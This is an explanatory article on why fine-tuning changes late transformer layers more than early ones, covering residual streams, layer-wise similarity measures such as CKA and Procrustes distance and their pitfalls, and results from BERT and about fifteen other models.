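# Delayed specialisation during fine-tuning: why late transformer layers change more than early ones

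## What fine-tuning changes inside a transformer

Delayed specialisation is the tendency of a transformer's late layers to change more than its early layers during fine-tuning. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all large language models. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a network already trained on a broad body of text to a narrower purpose, such as following instructions or classifying reviews. Researchers have found the pattern in models ranging from BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model Google released in 2018, to models about three hundred times that size. The evidence is less clear on why it happens and whether the layers that change most are the ones that produce the new behaviour.

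### Layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the final vectors into a probability for every token that could come next. According to *Transformers*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2025), the stack can have anywhere from 12 to 96 layers or more.

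The layers, also called blocks, have the same design. Each contains an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, a small network that processes each token on its own. In one of the textbook's examples, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", attention lets the vector for "it" take in information from "chicken". Each layer has its own weights, or parameters, which training adjusts.

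A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an output and adds that output to a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the residual stream. If $h_{l-1}$ is the stream for a token after layer $l-1$, and $f_l$ is whatever layer $l$ computes, then

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + f_l(h_{l-1}).$$

Repeating this from the first layer to the last gives

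$$h_L = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_1) + \dots + f_L(h_{L-1}),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's initial vector and $L$ is the number of layers. (Strictly, attention makes $f_l$ depend on the streams of other tokens too, which the formula leaves out.) What an early layer adds therefore stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, and every later layer works on an input that includes it. The values that the network computes for a particular input, such as $h_l$, are its activations. Early layers are those near the input and late layers those near the output. To compare models of different heights, researchers use relative depth, a layer's number divided by the number of layers, so layer 6 of 12 and layer 32 of 64 both sit at 0.5.

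### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values. *Large Language Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, explains that the model predicts the next token at each position in an enormous collection of text, and that its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The backpropagation algorithm then works backwards from the output to find how each weight affected the loss, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.

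Fine-tuning continues this process with new data, a new source of feedback, or both. *Post-training* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as training with the same loss on instructions paired with correct responses. In reinforcement learning, the model instead generates its own answers, a scoring system rates them (often a second model that has learned human preferences), and training makes the highly rated answers more likely.

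Developers also choose which weights to train. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. LoRA, a popular method that uses less memory, keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds to $W$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with an inner dimension of 16 adjusts about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Activations can still change throughout the network, because the model uses $W + AB$ in place of $W$.

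A modern model goes through several of these stages in sequence. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists pretraining, "midtraining" and an extension to longer texts, followed by SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone comparing a model before and after training therefore has to specify which stage they mean. The base model is the network before the training under study, and the fine-tuned model is the same network after it.

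Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the main pretraining stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model used 5.93 trillion tokens, while all post-training for the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion, less than 1% as many. Fine-tuning mostly adjusts a network that pretraining has already formed, so it is reasonable to ask where in the network those adjustments occur.

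### Weight change and representational change

Change in a layer can mean weight change, the difference between the layer's parameters before and after fine-tuning, or representational change, the difference between its activations when the original and fine-tuned models receive the same inputs. A layer's representations can change even when its weights do not.

Consider a toy network with two layers, where the residual stream is a single number. Layer 1 outputs half of its input and layer 2 outputs a copy of its input. If the network starts with 2, the stream is 2 + 1 = 3 after layer 1 and 3 + 3 = 6 after layer 2. Now suppose that fine-tuning alters only layer 1, so that it too outputs a full copy. The stream becomes 2 + 2 = 4 after layer 1 and 4 + 4 = 8 after layer 2. Layer 2 has exactly the weights it had before, yet the activation there has moved by 2, twice as far as the activation at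 layer 1. Anyone who plotted these movements against depth would see the larger change at the layer that training never touched. (As a proportion of the original value, the two changes are equal, at one third each, so the choice of measure matters as well.)

The change at layer 2 in this example is entirely inherited, meaning it comes from changed input. Local change comes from a layer's own new weights. In a real network, almost every layer has both kinds of change.

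Weights can also change without any visible effect on activations, because measured representational change depends on the inputs the researcher chose. If training alters only how a layer processes French, a comparison that uses English sentences may find no change in that layer's representations.

Changing a layer's weights can affect activations in that layer and later ones, but not in earlier ones. Freezing the embeddings and the bottom half of a network (keeping their weights fixed during training) therefore prevents activations in that half from changing. If only the top half is frozen, its activations can still change a great deal. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, included some runs with the bottom half of the layers frozen, and in those runs the freezing itself partly explains why change increases towards the output.

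### What "delayed specialisation" refers to

In most of the fine-tuned transformers examined so far, early activations stay close to their original values and the difference grows with depth, often steeply in the last few layers. Nadipalli (2025), in *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers*, fine-tuned BERT on film reviews, app reviews and news headlines, and found that the similarity between old and new activations began near its maximum of 1.0 and dropped most noticeably after layer 10 of 12. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used a different similarity score on the much larger OLMo2-32B. It stayed above 0.98 as far as layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer, a clear but modest drop. They also found larger weight changes in the top layers. The difference does not always peak at the last layer.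 *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a case where it was largest at the third-to-last layer. Still, Billa saw the difference grow with depth in all but one of 190 ordinary fine-tuning runs.

"Delayed" here refers to depth, not training time. An input passes through the early layers first, and structure specific to the new task appears in the later ones. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead uses "late specialization" to mean specialisation late in training, and compares how far weights move before and after an intermediate checkpoint.

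The phrase "delayed specialisation" has no established definition, and much of the relevant research does not use it. Billa uses the term "locality gradient" for the slope of a straight line fitted to representational change measured at seven relative depths from 0.10 to 1.00. A positive slope means that change increases towards the output.

Billa's term is also more cautious. A slope describes how much activations moved, whereas "specialisation" implies that they became better suited to the task, which large movement does not establish. Specialisation is also possible when activations move little. Nadipalli trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a few active features that people can often interpret, on layers 3, 6 and 12 of BERT. In the base model, layer 3 features responded mainly to prepositions, articles and other structural words. After fine-tuning on film reviews,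 features at that layer responded strongly to "cast", "plot" and "director", even though the similarity score for early layers was close to 1.0.

Those two results are compatible, since Nadipalli averaged the activations before comparing them, and averaging can hide changes that affect only certain words. But the feature evidence gives only limited reason to doubt that early layers stay wholly general, because Nadipalli interpreted just the three most variable features in each case, and a feature from one autoencoder may not have a counterpart in another.

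### An older idea from image networks

The distinction between general early layers and specific late ones predates the transformer. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) starts from the well-known fact that the first layer of an image-processing network nearly always learns to detect edges and blobs of colour, whatever the task. The last layer of a classifier has one output per category, so it must be specific to its task. Features must therefore change from general to specific somewhere between the two.

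To find out where, they divided the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into random halves A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They then copied the first few layers of the A network, froze them, placed new random layers on top, and trained the new layers on B. If the hybrid did as well as a network trained on B from the start, the copied layers were general. As a control, they built the same kind of hybrid with layers copied from the B network.

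Layers 1 and 2 transferred from A to B almost perfectly. Performance slipped slightly with three copied layers and fell further with four to seven. The B-to-B control hybrids also did worse when the cut fell in the middle of the network, especially after layers 4 and 5, even though their task had not changed. Yosinski and colleagues attributed this to co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers had come to depend on each other during joint training and that training new upper layers alone could not restore this dependence. Specificity explained most of the loss only at layers 6 and 7. The loss was also larger when the tasks were less similar. When A contained man-made objects and B natural ones, performance dropped 25% by the final copied layer, compared with 8% for the random halves.

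This is good evidence that late features are more closely tied to the task a network first learned, and it suggests why late layers might need more adjustment for a new one. But it does not measure delayed specialisation, because Yosinski and colleagues tested how useful old features were while frozen, not how far features move when every layer is free to train. Their networks were also shallow by current standards and had no residual stream. It is natural to infer that late layers change most because their features are more specific, but the experiments did not test this. *IRIS* (2026), a study of image-processing transformers, still cites the result as background when asking at which depth fine-tuning should begin.

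### Why depth matters for monitoring

A developer or auditor may want to inspect a fine-tuned model's activations, because tests of its behaviour cover only the situations that someone thought to try. Inspecting all the activations takes a lot of storage and computation. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a model with 40 layers, inputs of 256 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers produces about 42 million numbers per input, or roughly 84 gigabytes for a thousand inputs at two bytes per number. They judged it infeasible to store everything, so they computed their statistics on the fly. Interpreting the activations takes more computation, since researchers usually train a separate tool for each layer they study. Nadipalli studied only three of BERT's twelve layers to keep the computation manageable, and BERT is far smaller than the models that people now want to monitor.

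Examining a single layer takes less work than examining them all, but that layer could easily be one that shows little of what fine-tuning changed. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models, from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. At each layer they fed the intermediate activations straight into the model's output stage, a technique called the logit lens, and scored the resulting predictions. Early layers gave poor predictions both before and after fine-tuning, and most of the improvement appeared in later layers, so someone who applied this method only to an early layer would have seen little sign of fine-tuning.

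The monitor may miss some information about the task in early layers because it relies on the output stage, which learned to decode the last layer's activations. An early layer could contain that information in a form the output stage cannot decode. Moving the monitor to whichever layer changed most would not reliably fix this, because Li and colleagues found that the layers with the largest changes were generally not the ones with the most components important to the task.

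## How change at a layer is measured

A depth profile needs one number per layer, and there are several ways to compute it. Each measure leaves out some kinds of change, and two measures can give quite different profiles for the same fine-tuned model.

### Weight change

The simplest measure needs no inputs. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and takes the overall size of the difference:

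$$\Delta W^{(l)} = \sqrt{\sum_{W \in \text{layer } l} \|W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}}\|_F^2}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Zhao and colleagues applied this formula to the four attention matrices in each layer, so their weight profile omits the feed-forward part, which usually has more parameters.

Absolute change tends to look large in layers whose original weights were large. Relative weight change corrects for this by dividing the size of the change by the norm of the original weights. A change of size 1 is 10% of a layer with norm 10, but 1% of a layer with norm 100.

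Neither version measures what the new weights do. A small change along a direction that many inputs use can matter more than a large change along one that few inputs use. Weight change also misses inherited change completely.

### Comparing activations input by input

Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be a layer's activations for input $i$ in the base and fine-tuned models, with $n$ inputs in total. The mean cosine similarity is

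$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i \cdot y_i}{\|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|}.$$

It is 1 if every activation keeps its direction and 0 if every activation turns by a right angle. Changes in length do not affect it.

Cosine similarity can also stay high because two vectors share one very large component. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, even though their second coordinates have opposite signs. Language models often have such large components. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with very large middle-layer activations, one or two directions accounted for 50 to 90% of the variance in those layers. A cosine of 0.98 can therefore mean very different amounts of change in two models.

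Mean shift is the distance between the average activations, $\|\bar{y} - \bar{x}\|$. It detects a displacement common to all inputs, but movements in opposite directions cancel out. It also depends on the scale of the activations. In OLMo2-32B, Zhao and colleagues found a mean shift below 1 through most of the network and above 12 at the last layer. Part of the rise may come from scale, because they found that activations become much larger in roughly the last fifth of the layers. Dividing the shift by the typical length of an activation would make the layers easier to compare.

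### Comparing how activations arrange the inputs

Two networks trained separately need not use the same coordinates, so comparing their activations number by number makes little sense. Researchers instead measure whether the networks arrange the same inputs in the same way. They later applied these measures to fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model, however, starts with the base model's coordinates, so a rotation of its activations is a real change that later layers have to adjust to.

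Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances between inputs. Following Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, let $D^X_{ij} = d(x_i, x_j)$ be the distance between inputs $i$ and $j$ in the base model, and $D^Y_{ij}$ the same for the fine-tuned model. Then

$$\text{RSA} = \rho_s\big(D^X_{ij},\, D^Y_{ij}\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i<j,$$

where $\rho_s$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. As *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) points out, only the order of the distances counts, not their size. The researcher also has to choose the distance $d$, and this choice can decide the result.

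Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products instead. Put the activations into matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input, and subtract the mean from each column. Linear CKA is then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

An equivalent method is to make a table of inner products between every pair of inputs for each model, and take the cosine between the two tables. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating all the activations or multiplying them by a constant does not change it. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA for neural networks because some earlier measures gave the same score after any invertible linear transformation. The paper showed that no such measure can give meaningful results when activations have more dimensions than there are inputs, which is common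 in language models.

Procrustes distance is what remains after the best possible rotation of one set of activations onto the other. In the version that Billa uses,

$$\Delta_P = \min_{R}\|\tilde{X} - \tilde{Y}R\|_F,$$

where $R$ ranges over rotations and reflections, and $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{Y}$ are the centred matrices divided by their Frobenius norms. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and at most $\sqrt{2}$. Because of the centring and scaling, it does not detect a constant offset or uniform growth. Other versions of Procrustes distance omit these steps and do detect them.

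### A worked example with four inputs

Suppose a layer's activations for four inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Each activation vector has an inner product of 1 with itself, −1 with its negative and 0 with the other two.

Rotating every activation by 90 degrees gives (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 0). Each activation is at right angles to its old value, so the mean cosine is 0. But the rotation doesn't change the inner products between different inputs' activations, so CKA is 1. Rotating the points back gives a perfect match, so the Procrustes distance is 0.

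Adding (5, 0) to the original points instead gives (6, 0), (5, 1), (4, 0) and (5, −1). The mean shift is 5. The four cosines are 1, 0.196, −1 and 0.196, with a mean of about 0.10. CKA is still 1, because centring subtracts the offset before the comparison. CKA therefore does not detect a constant offset of any size, which matters because fine-tuning on a narrow topic can leave such an offset.

Doubling the first coordinate of each original point gives a third case. No activation changes direction, so the mean cosine is 1, but the shape changes from a square to a diamond twice as wide as it is tall.

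| Change to the four points | Mean cosine | Mean shift | RSA, straight-line distance | RSA, cosine distance | CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 90 degrees | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Add (5, 0) | 0.10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Double the first coordinate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 |

The RSA results swing between 0 and 1 partly because four points give only six distances. But the two RSA columns show completely different results for the offset and the stretch, and they differ only in the choice of distance.

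### How CKA can mislead

CKA barely responds to small changes. Let $\varepsilon$ be the relative change in the centred table of inner products. *AttnDiff* (2026), a paper on identifying which model another was derived from, proves that

$$1 - \text{CKA} \le 2\varepsilon^2.$$

A 10% change in the table can thus lower CKA by at most 0.02, so a CKA of 0.98 means that the table has changed by at least 10%. A CKA of 0.94, the value at the last layer of OLMo2-32B, means a change of at least 17%. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives a similar result and treats it as an advantage, since small disturbances do not affect the score much. In a depth profile, however, this insensitivity can make modest change in early and middle layers look like no change.

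For example, one of Billa's runs continued next-word training on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Measured as 1 − CKA, the change was 0.000 to three decimal places at the first six of seven depths and 0.081 at the last. Procrustes distance rose from 0.007 to 0.075 over the first six depths, then reached 0.278 at the last. Summed over all seven depths, the last accounts for all of the change by CKA but only 56% by Procrustes distance. Both measures increase towards the last depth, but only CKA makes the rest of the network look unchanged.

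Large components also have more influence on CKA. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) traces this to the singular values of $X^\top Y$, which give the strength of each pattern that the two sets of activations share. CKA adds up their squares, while Procrustes distance depends on their plain sum. If two shared patterns have strengths of 100 and 1, the stronger one counts 10,000 times as much in CKA but only 100 times as much in Procrustes distance. A few very large dimensions can therefore keep CKA close to 1 even when all the other dimensions change. For this reason, *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five dimensions with the highest variance before computing CKA. That seems a sensible check, although the number five is arbitrary and the removed dimensions may themselves have changed.

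CKA can also fall sharply when little of importance has changed. In the four-point example, if only the point (1, 0) moves further and further to the right, CKA falls towards 0.47, although the other three activations stay fixed. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result for any subset of points moved in any direction. With tens of thousands of inputs, moving the activation of a single input far enough can bring CKA close to 0.

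They then tested this on an image classifier with ten categories. They took the activations just before the output for 10,000 images and moved some of these activations in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between categories. CKA fell almost to 0, yet a linear classifier still had over 90% accuracy on both the original and the altered activations.

Davari and colleagues also trained the classifier to produce whatever CKA scores they chose while keeping its outputs the same. Accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5% when they made all of its layers look alike, and to 85.4% when they made the layers look as different as possible. It was also 85.5% when they made the grid of layer-by-layer scores form the shape of a Christmas tree.

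These manipulations were deliberate, and Davari and colleagues wrote that some of them may never arise in ordinary uses of CKA. But the experiments show that a CKA score alone cannot establish whether a network's behaviour has changed. Switching to another measure may not solve the problem either. A survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), describes a benchmark that tested more than 20 similarity measures against differences in model behaviour, and none was consistently the best.

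### Similarity of SAE features

All the measures described so far treat an activation as a point in space. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) notes that two layers can score highly on CKA and still encode different features. Layers that score poorly can also have related features. Sparse autoencoders can be used to compare features directly.

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) passed activations from before and after fine-tuning through the same sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Google had trained on the original model. The SAE converts each activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths, $z(x)$. Chopra took the cosine between $z(x_i)$ and $z(y_i)$, where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the activations before and after fine-tuning, and averaged it over tokens and examples. When Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, was fine-tuned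 on 2,000 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the cosine at layer 22 was 0.960 between the activations themselves and 0.557 between their SAE features.

The earlier vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) show how the two can differ so much. If an SAE subtracts the shared part, (100, 0), and has one feature for "up" and one for "down", the first vector activates only "up" and the second only "down". The cosine is 0.9998 between the original vectors but 0 between their feature activations.

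Chopra interprets any change in the SAE's output as a real change in the model's representations, since the SAE stays fixed. The activations must have changed, but even a slight change can switch an SAE feature on or off, because a feature is active only when its input passes a threshold. The SAE may also work less well on activations unlike those it was trained on. A feature cosine of 0.557 therefore does not mean that fine-tuning replaced 44% of what the layer represents.

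### Choices that shape a profile

The choice of inputs can matter more than the choice of measure. Khaous and Wisniewski tested how well speech models recover the known acoustic arrangement of vowels. Trained models scored 0.0545 higher on representational similarity analysis (RSA) than simple descriptions of the sound did. Comparing a different set of the same number of vowels changed that gap by 0.146 on average. Such choices changed the ranking of languages but not the ranking of models. The study did not look at fine-tuning, where the effects may differ in size.

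Billa made a similar check on BERT. The main experiments used 290 mathematical and relational test items, although the fine-tuning data came from Wikipedia. When 290 Wikipedia sentences replaced these items, the upward trend remained and the five training objectives kept the same order of steepness. The slopes changed by up to 29%, and the slope for predicting masked words fell from 0.265 to 0.207.

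The number of inputs also affects the score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that even unrelated activations have an expected CKA above zero, and that this chance level rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Similarity scores based on Procrustes distance have a similar chance level. For random noise spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, the expected CKA with $n$ inputs is roughly $d/(n+d)$, or about 0.73 for 290 inputs and BERT's 768 dimensions. Real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions, so their chance level is usually much lower, but it can differ from layer to layer.

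Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level by shuffling one model's inputs, so that the rows no longer match, and recomputing the score many times. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that control robots, includes this kind of check. The CKA between two layers fell from 0.79 to 0.02 after shuffling, so chance explained very little of the similarity. Another option is a debiased form of CKA, which *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends for small samples.

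Researchers must also decide which tokens to use. Billa averaged over all the tokens in each input, while Zhao and colleagues analysed both averages and individual tokens. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compared translation models with their base model separately on the original text and its translation. For translation out of English, CKA on the English tokens remained moderate at layers 34 and 35, while CKA on the translated tokens fell as low as 0.15 to 0.27 at layer 36. These results come from different layers, so the choice of tokens may not explain the whole difference.

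Most current language models normalise the residual stream after the final layer, rescaling each vector and then multiplying each dimension by a learned factor. The widely used Hugging Face code for Qwen2 and Llama returns the last set of activations with this normalisation applied and all the earlier ones without it, so the last point of a profile built from that output is measured differently from the rest. If normalisation shrinks a few dominant dimensions, CKA could drop there even if the last layer did nothing unusual. A sudden jump at the final depth, like the one in Billa's OPT run, is more convincing if it also appears in activations taken before the normalisation.

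### What a sound profile reports

A profile should include at least two measures that are insensitive to different kinds of change. CKA and Procrustes distance are a common pair, and their slopes had the same sign in all 226 of Billa's main runs. But both are insensitive to rotations and, as Billa computes them, to constant offsets, so their agreement cannot rule out either kind of change. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) pairs CKA with a centred form of cosine similarity, which is sensitive to rotation. Mean shift, if added, would detect a constant offset.

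The profile should also use two sets of inputs, one resembling the fine-tuning data and one unrelated to it. If a layer changes only on the related inputs, the change is probably specific to the task. If it changes equally on both, fine-tuning may have altered something more general, such as the style of the model's answers.

Finally, measuring how much a profile varies by chance requires repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds. Billa did this three times for some objectives. For predicting masked words with BERT, the slope averaged 0.269 with a standard deviation of 0.008. For SimCSE, which trains a model to give similar vectors to two versions of the same sentence, the slope on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model averaged 0.424 with a standard deviation of 0.136. A difference of 0.1 between two single runs would therefore be meaningful for BERT, but could easily be due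 to chance for SimCSE on Pythia.

The fine-tuned models should also be compared with each other at every layer. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* does this for four robot-control models fine-tuned on different sets of tasks. Their cosine similarity was 0.998 to 0.999 at layer 16, but 0.973 to 0.992 at layer 31. Late layers differed more even between fine-tuned models, so a single threshold for "unusual change" across all layers would flag late layers too readily.

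## Where models change, and when in training

Much of the early evidence about which layers change comes from BERT, whose 12 layers made it practical to compare every layer before and after fine-tuning. Later studies of larger models and other kinds of training mostly agree that late layers change most, but they disagree about how much of the network changes. A few studies also saved copies of the model during training, so we can see when the change happens.

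### BERT

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on three tasks: natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), question answering (marking the words in a passage that answer a question) and dependency parsing (identifying the grammatical links between words, such as which noun is the subject of which verb). They then used representational similarity analysis to compare each layer's representations of 5,000 Wikipedia tokens with those from the same layer of the original model. To reduce the effect of chance, they pretrained BERT from scratch three times, fine-tuned each copy and averaged the results.

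The layers closest to the input barely changed on any of the tasks, but the tasks differed greatly in where larger changes began. The inference model still had a similarity of 0.84 to the original at the second-to-last layer, so most of its change was at the very top. The question-answering model stayed close to the original through layer 7 and then diverged steeply. The parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5. "The top layers" can therefore mean the last one or two layers for one task and more than half of the network for another.

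The parsing result is surprising because earlier work had found that BERT already contains much of the information needed for parsing. Merchant and colleagues checked it with a different method, training probes to recover sentence structure from each layer. The probes did better on the parsing model than on the original from about layer 5 upwards. They suggested that building a tree of grammatical links takes several layers of processing, but did not test this.

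The inference model differed much more from the original on sentence pairs from the inference dataset than on Wikipedia sentences. The question-answering model also changed more on question-answering inputs. The models had not seen these examples in training, but using training examples instead made little difference. The figure of 0.84 therefore understates how much the inference model changed on the inputs it was trained to handle.

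BERT retained linguistic information after fine-tuning, despite large changes near the output. Merchant and colleagues trained new probes for eight linguistic properties, including parts of speech and the roles that words play in an event. No score fell by more than 3 points after fine-tuning on any task, whereas a BERT with random weights scored 6 to 41 points below the original.

In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) fine-tuned BERT to label words, for example as nouns or verbs. At each layer, the activations of words with the same label formed a cluster. Zhou and Srikumar measured the distance between every pair of clusters before and after fine-tuning, then correlated the two sets of distances. The correlation stayed above 0.5 even in the upper layers, so labels that started far apart tended to stay far apart.

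A correlation of this kind does not change when all distances grow by the same factor, and the clusters did move apart. A linear classifier could already separate the labels in the original model, so some of the movement in late layers was more than the task strictly required. Zhou and Srikumar suggested that wider gaps help the model classify new examples, since more possible boundaries fit between the clusters.

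They also found that the lower layers do move. They tracked the centre of each cluster and plotted its movement along the two main directions of change. The movements spanned about 4 by 6 units at layer 2, compared with 25 by 20 at layer 12. Most labels in the lower layers moved in nearly the same direction. A shift common to all the labels would make them no easier to tell apart. CKA also ignores constant offsets, so the early part of a depth profile can be flat even when those layers have moved somewhat.

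Chopra found something similar in Gemma 3 1B, a much newer model that generates text. After subtracting the average change, Chopra looked for the directions that explained most of the remaining differences between old and new activations. The leading direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance at layer 7 of 26, depending on the task, but only 17% to 33% at layer 22. This suggests that early changes were simpler as well as smaller, although one unusually large activation dimension could produce the same result.

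### Fifteen models under ordinary training

BERT is an encoder, so each token can use information from tokens on both sides of it. Most current language models are decoders, in which a token can only use what came before it. To find out whether the pattern extends beyond encoders, Billa measured it in 15 models. The main experiment used nine of them, with 110 to 350 million parameters. Three were encoders (two sizes of BERT and the related RoBERTa) and four were decoders (GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and CodeGen). The other two, Mamba and RWKV, are not transformers. They carry a running summary through the text instead of using attention.

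Billa trained each model on Wikipedia sentences with four or five objectives. One continued pretraining, with encoders predicting missing words and the other models predicting the next word. Another had the model fill in missing stretches of text. SimCSE and Barlow Twins, called contrastive objectives here, trained the model to produce matching vectors for two versions of a sentence. The two BERT models also learned to judge whether one sentence follows another in a document.

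Each combination of model and objective went through five versions of training:

- a lower learning rate for layers nearer the input, which Billa calls the standard condition;
- the same learning rate for every layer;
- LoRA;
- frozen normalisation parameters;
- a frozen bottom half.

Of the 190 runs, 189 had a positive slope. The exception was CodeGen trained with Barlow Twins and frozen normalisation parameters, which had a slope of −0.03 and changed most at the shallowest depth. Billa also trained six larger OPT and Pythia models, with 1.3 to 6.9 billion parameters, on two objectives each, and all 12 slopes were positive.

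Two of the five versions, covering 76 of the 190 runs, make this result more likely. One freezes the bottom half of the network, which limits change there. The other, the standard condition, lowers the learning rate by 5% with each layer down the network, so the lowest layer learns at about 57% of the top layer's rate in a 12-layer model and about 31% in a 24-layer model.

The 38 runs with a uniform learning rate are a fairer test, and all of them had a positive slope. When the 12-layer BERT-base was trained to predict missing words, the choice of learning rates barely affected the slope, which averaged 0.259 across the five versions with a standard deviation of 0.004. Lower learning rates near the input therefore do not explain the pattern. A uniform learning rate still allows some layers to move further than others, so Billa also ran an equal-step control.

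### A positive slope does not always mean a peak at the end

Billa describes the profiles with a positive slope as rising steadily or almost steadily towards the output, but the individual runs are less regular. By Procrustes distance, the last of the seven depths changed most in 174 of the 190 runs. In the other 16, the change peaked earlier, although 15 of those still had a positive slope. Thirteen of the 16 came from Pythia and CodeGen.

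In the standard condition, Pythia trained with SimCSE changed most in the middle of the network. The Procrustes distance rose from 0.13 at a relative depth of 0.10 to 1.18 at 0.40, which is large given that the highest possible value is about 1.41. It stayed close to that level as far as 0.90, then fell to 0.57 at the last depth. The slope was still 0.42, steeper than in most of Pythia's other runs, because the first depth had changed so little.

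The same model and objective gave a very different profile with LoRA. The distance stayed below 0.12 through the first six depths and reached 0.48 at the last. None of the 16 unusual profiles came from a run with LoRA or a frozen bottom half. Predicting where a model has changed therefore requires knowing the training method as well as the objective.

### How much of the change is at the last layer

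Billa calculated how much of the total change across all seven depths came from the last one. If the change were spread evenly, this share would be 14%. The first column of figures in the table gives Billa's averages across all objectives and the five versions of training, measured with CKA. The other two columns, calculated from Billa's results for individual runs, compare CKA with Procrustes distance on one run per model, which used continued pretraining with a uniform learning rate.

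| Model | Type | Layers | CKA, average of runs | CKA, single run | Procrustes, single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | Encoder | 12 | 37% | 31% | 21% |
| BERT-base | Encoder | 12 | 41% | 41% | 26% |
| BERT-large | Encoder | 24 | 57% | 61% | 32% |
| Pythia-160m | Decoder | 12 | 47% | 49% | 25% |
| CodeGen-350M | Decoder | 20 | 56% | 54% | 23% |
| GPT-2 medium | Decoder | 24 | 98% | 98% | 56% |
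| OPT-125m | Decoder | 12 | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| RWKV-169m | Recurrent network | 12 | 57% | 48% | 32% |
| Mamba-130m | State-space model | 24 | 69% | 80% | 42% |

GPT-2 and OPT had the most concentrated change by either measure, but Procrustes distance shows that the rest of the network also changed.

Billa suggests that running a layer's attention and feed-forward parts in parallel spreads change more widely. In Pythia and CodeGen, both parts read the same input and the model adds their outputs together. In GPT-2 and OPT, the attention part runs first and the feed-forward part works on the result. But these models also differ in their training data and other details, and BERT uses the same design as GPT-2 and OPT without showing such an extreme concentration.

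The final normalisation of the residual stream may also contribute to the jump in GPT-2 and OPT. Pythia and CodeGen also have a final normalisation, which could help explain why some of their profiles drop at the last depth.

### Steeper profiles for less familiar objectives

The slope also depended on the training objective. In GPT-2, it averaged 0.47 for continued next-word prediction and 0.87 for SimCSE. In BERT-large, it was 0.45 for predicting missing words and 0.69 for SimCSE.

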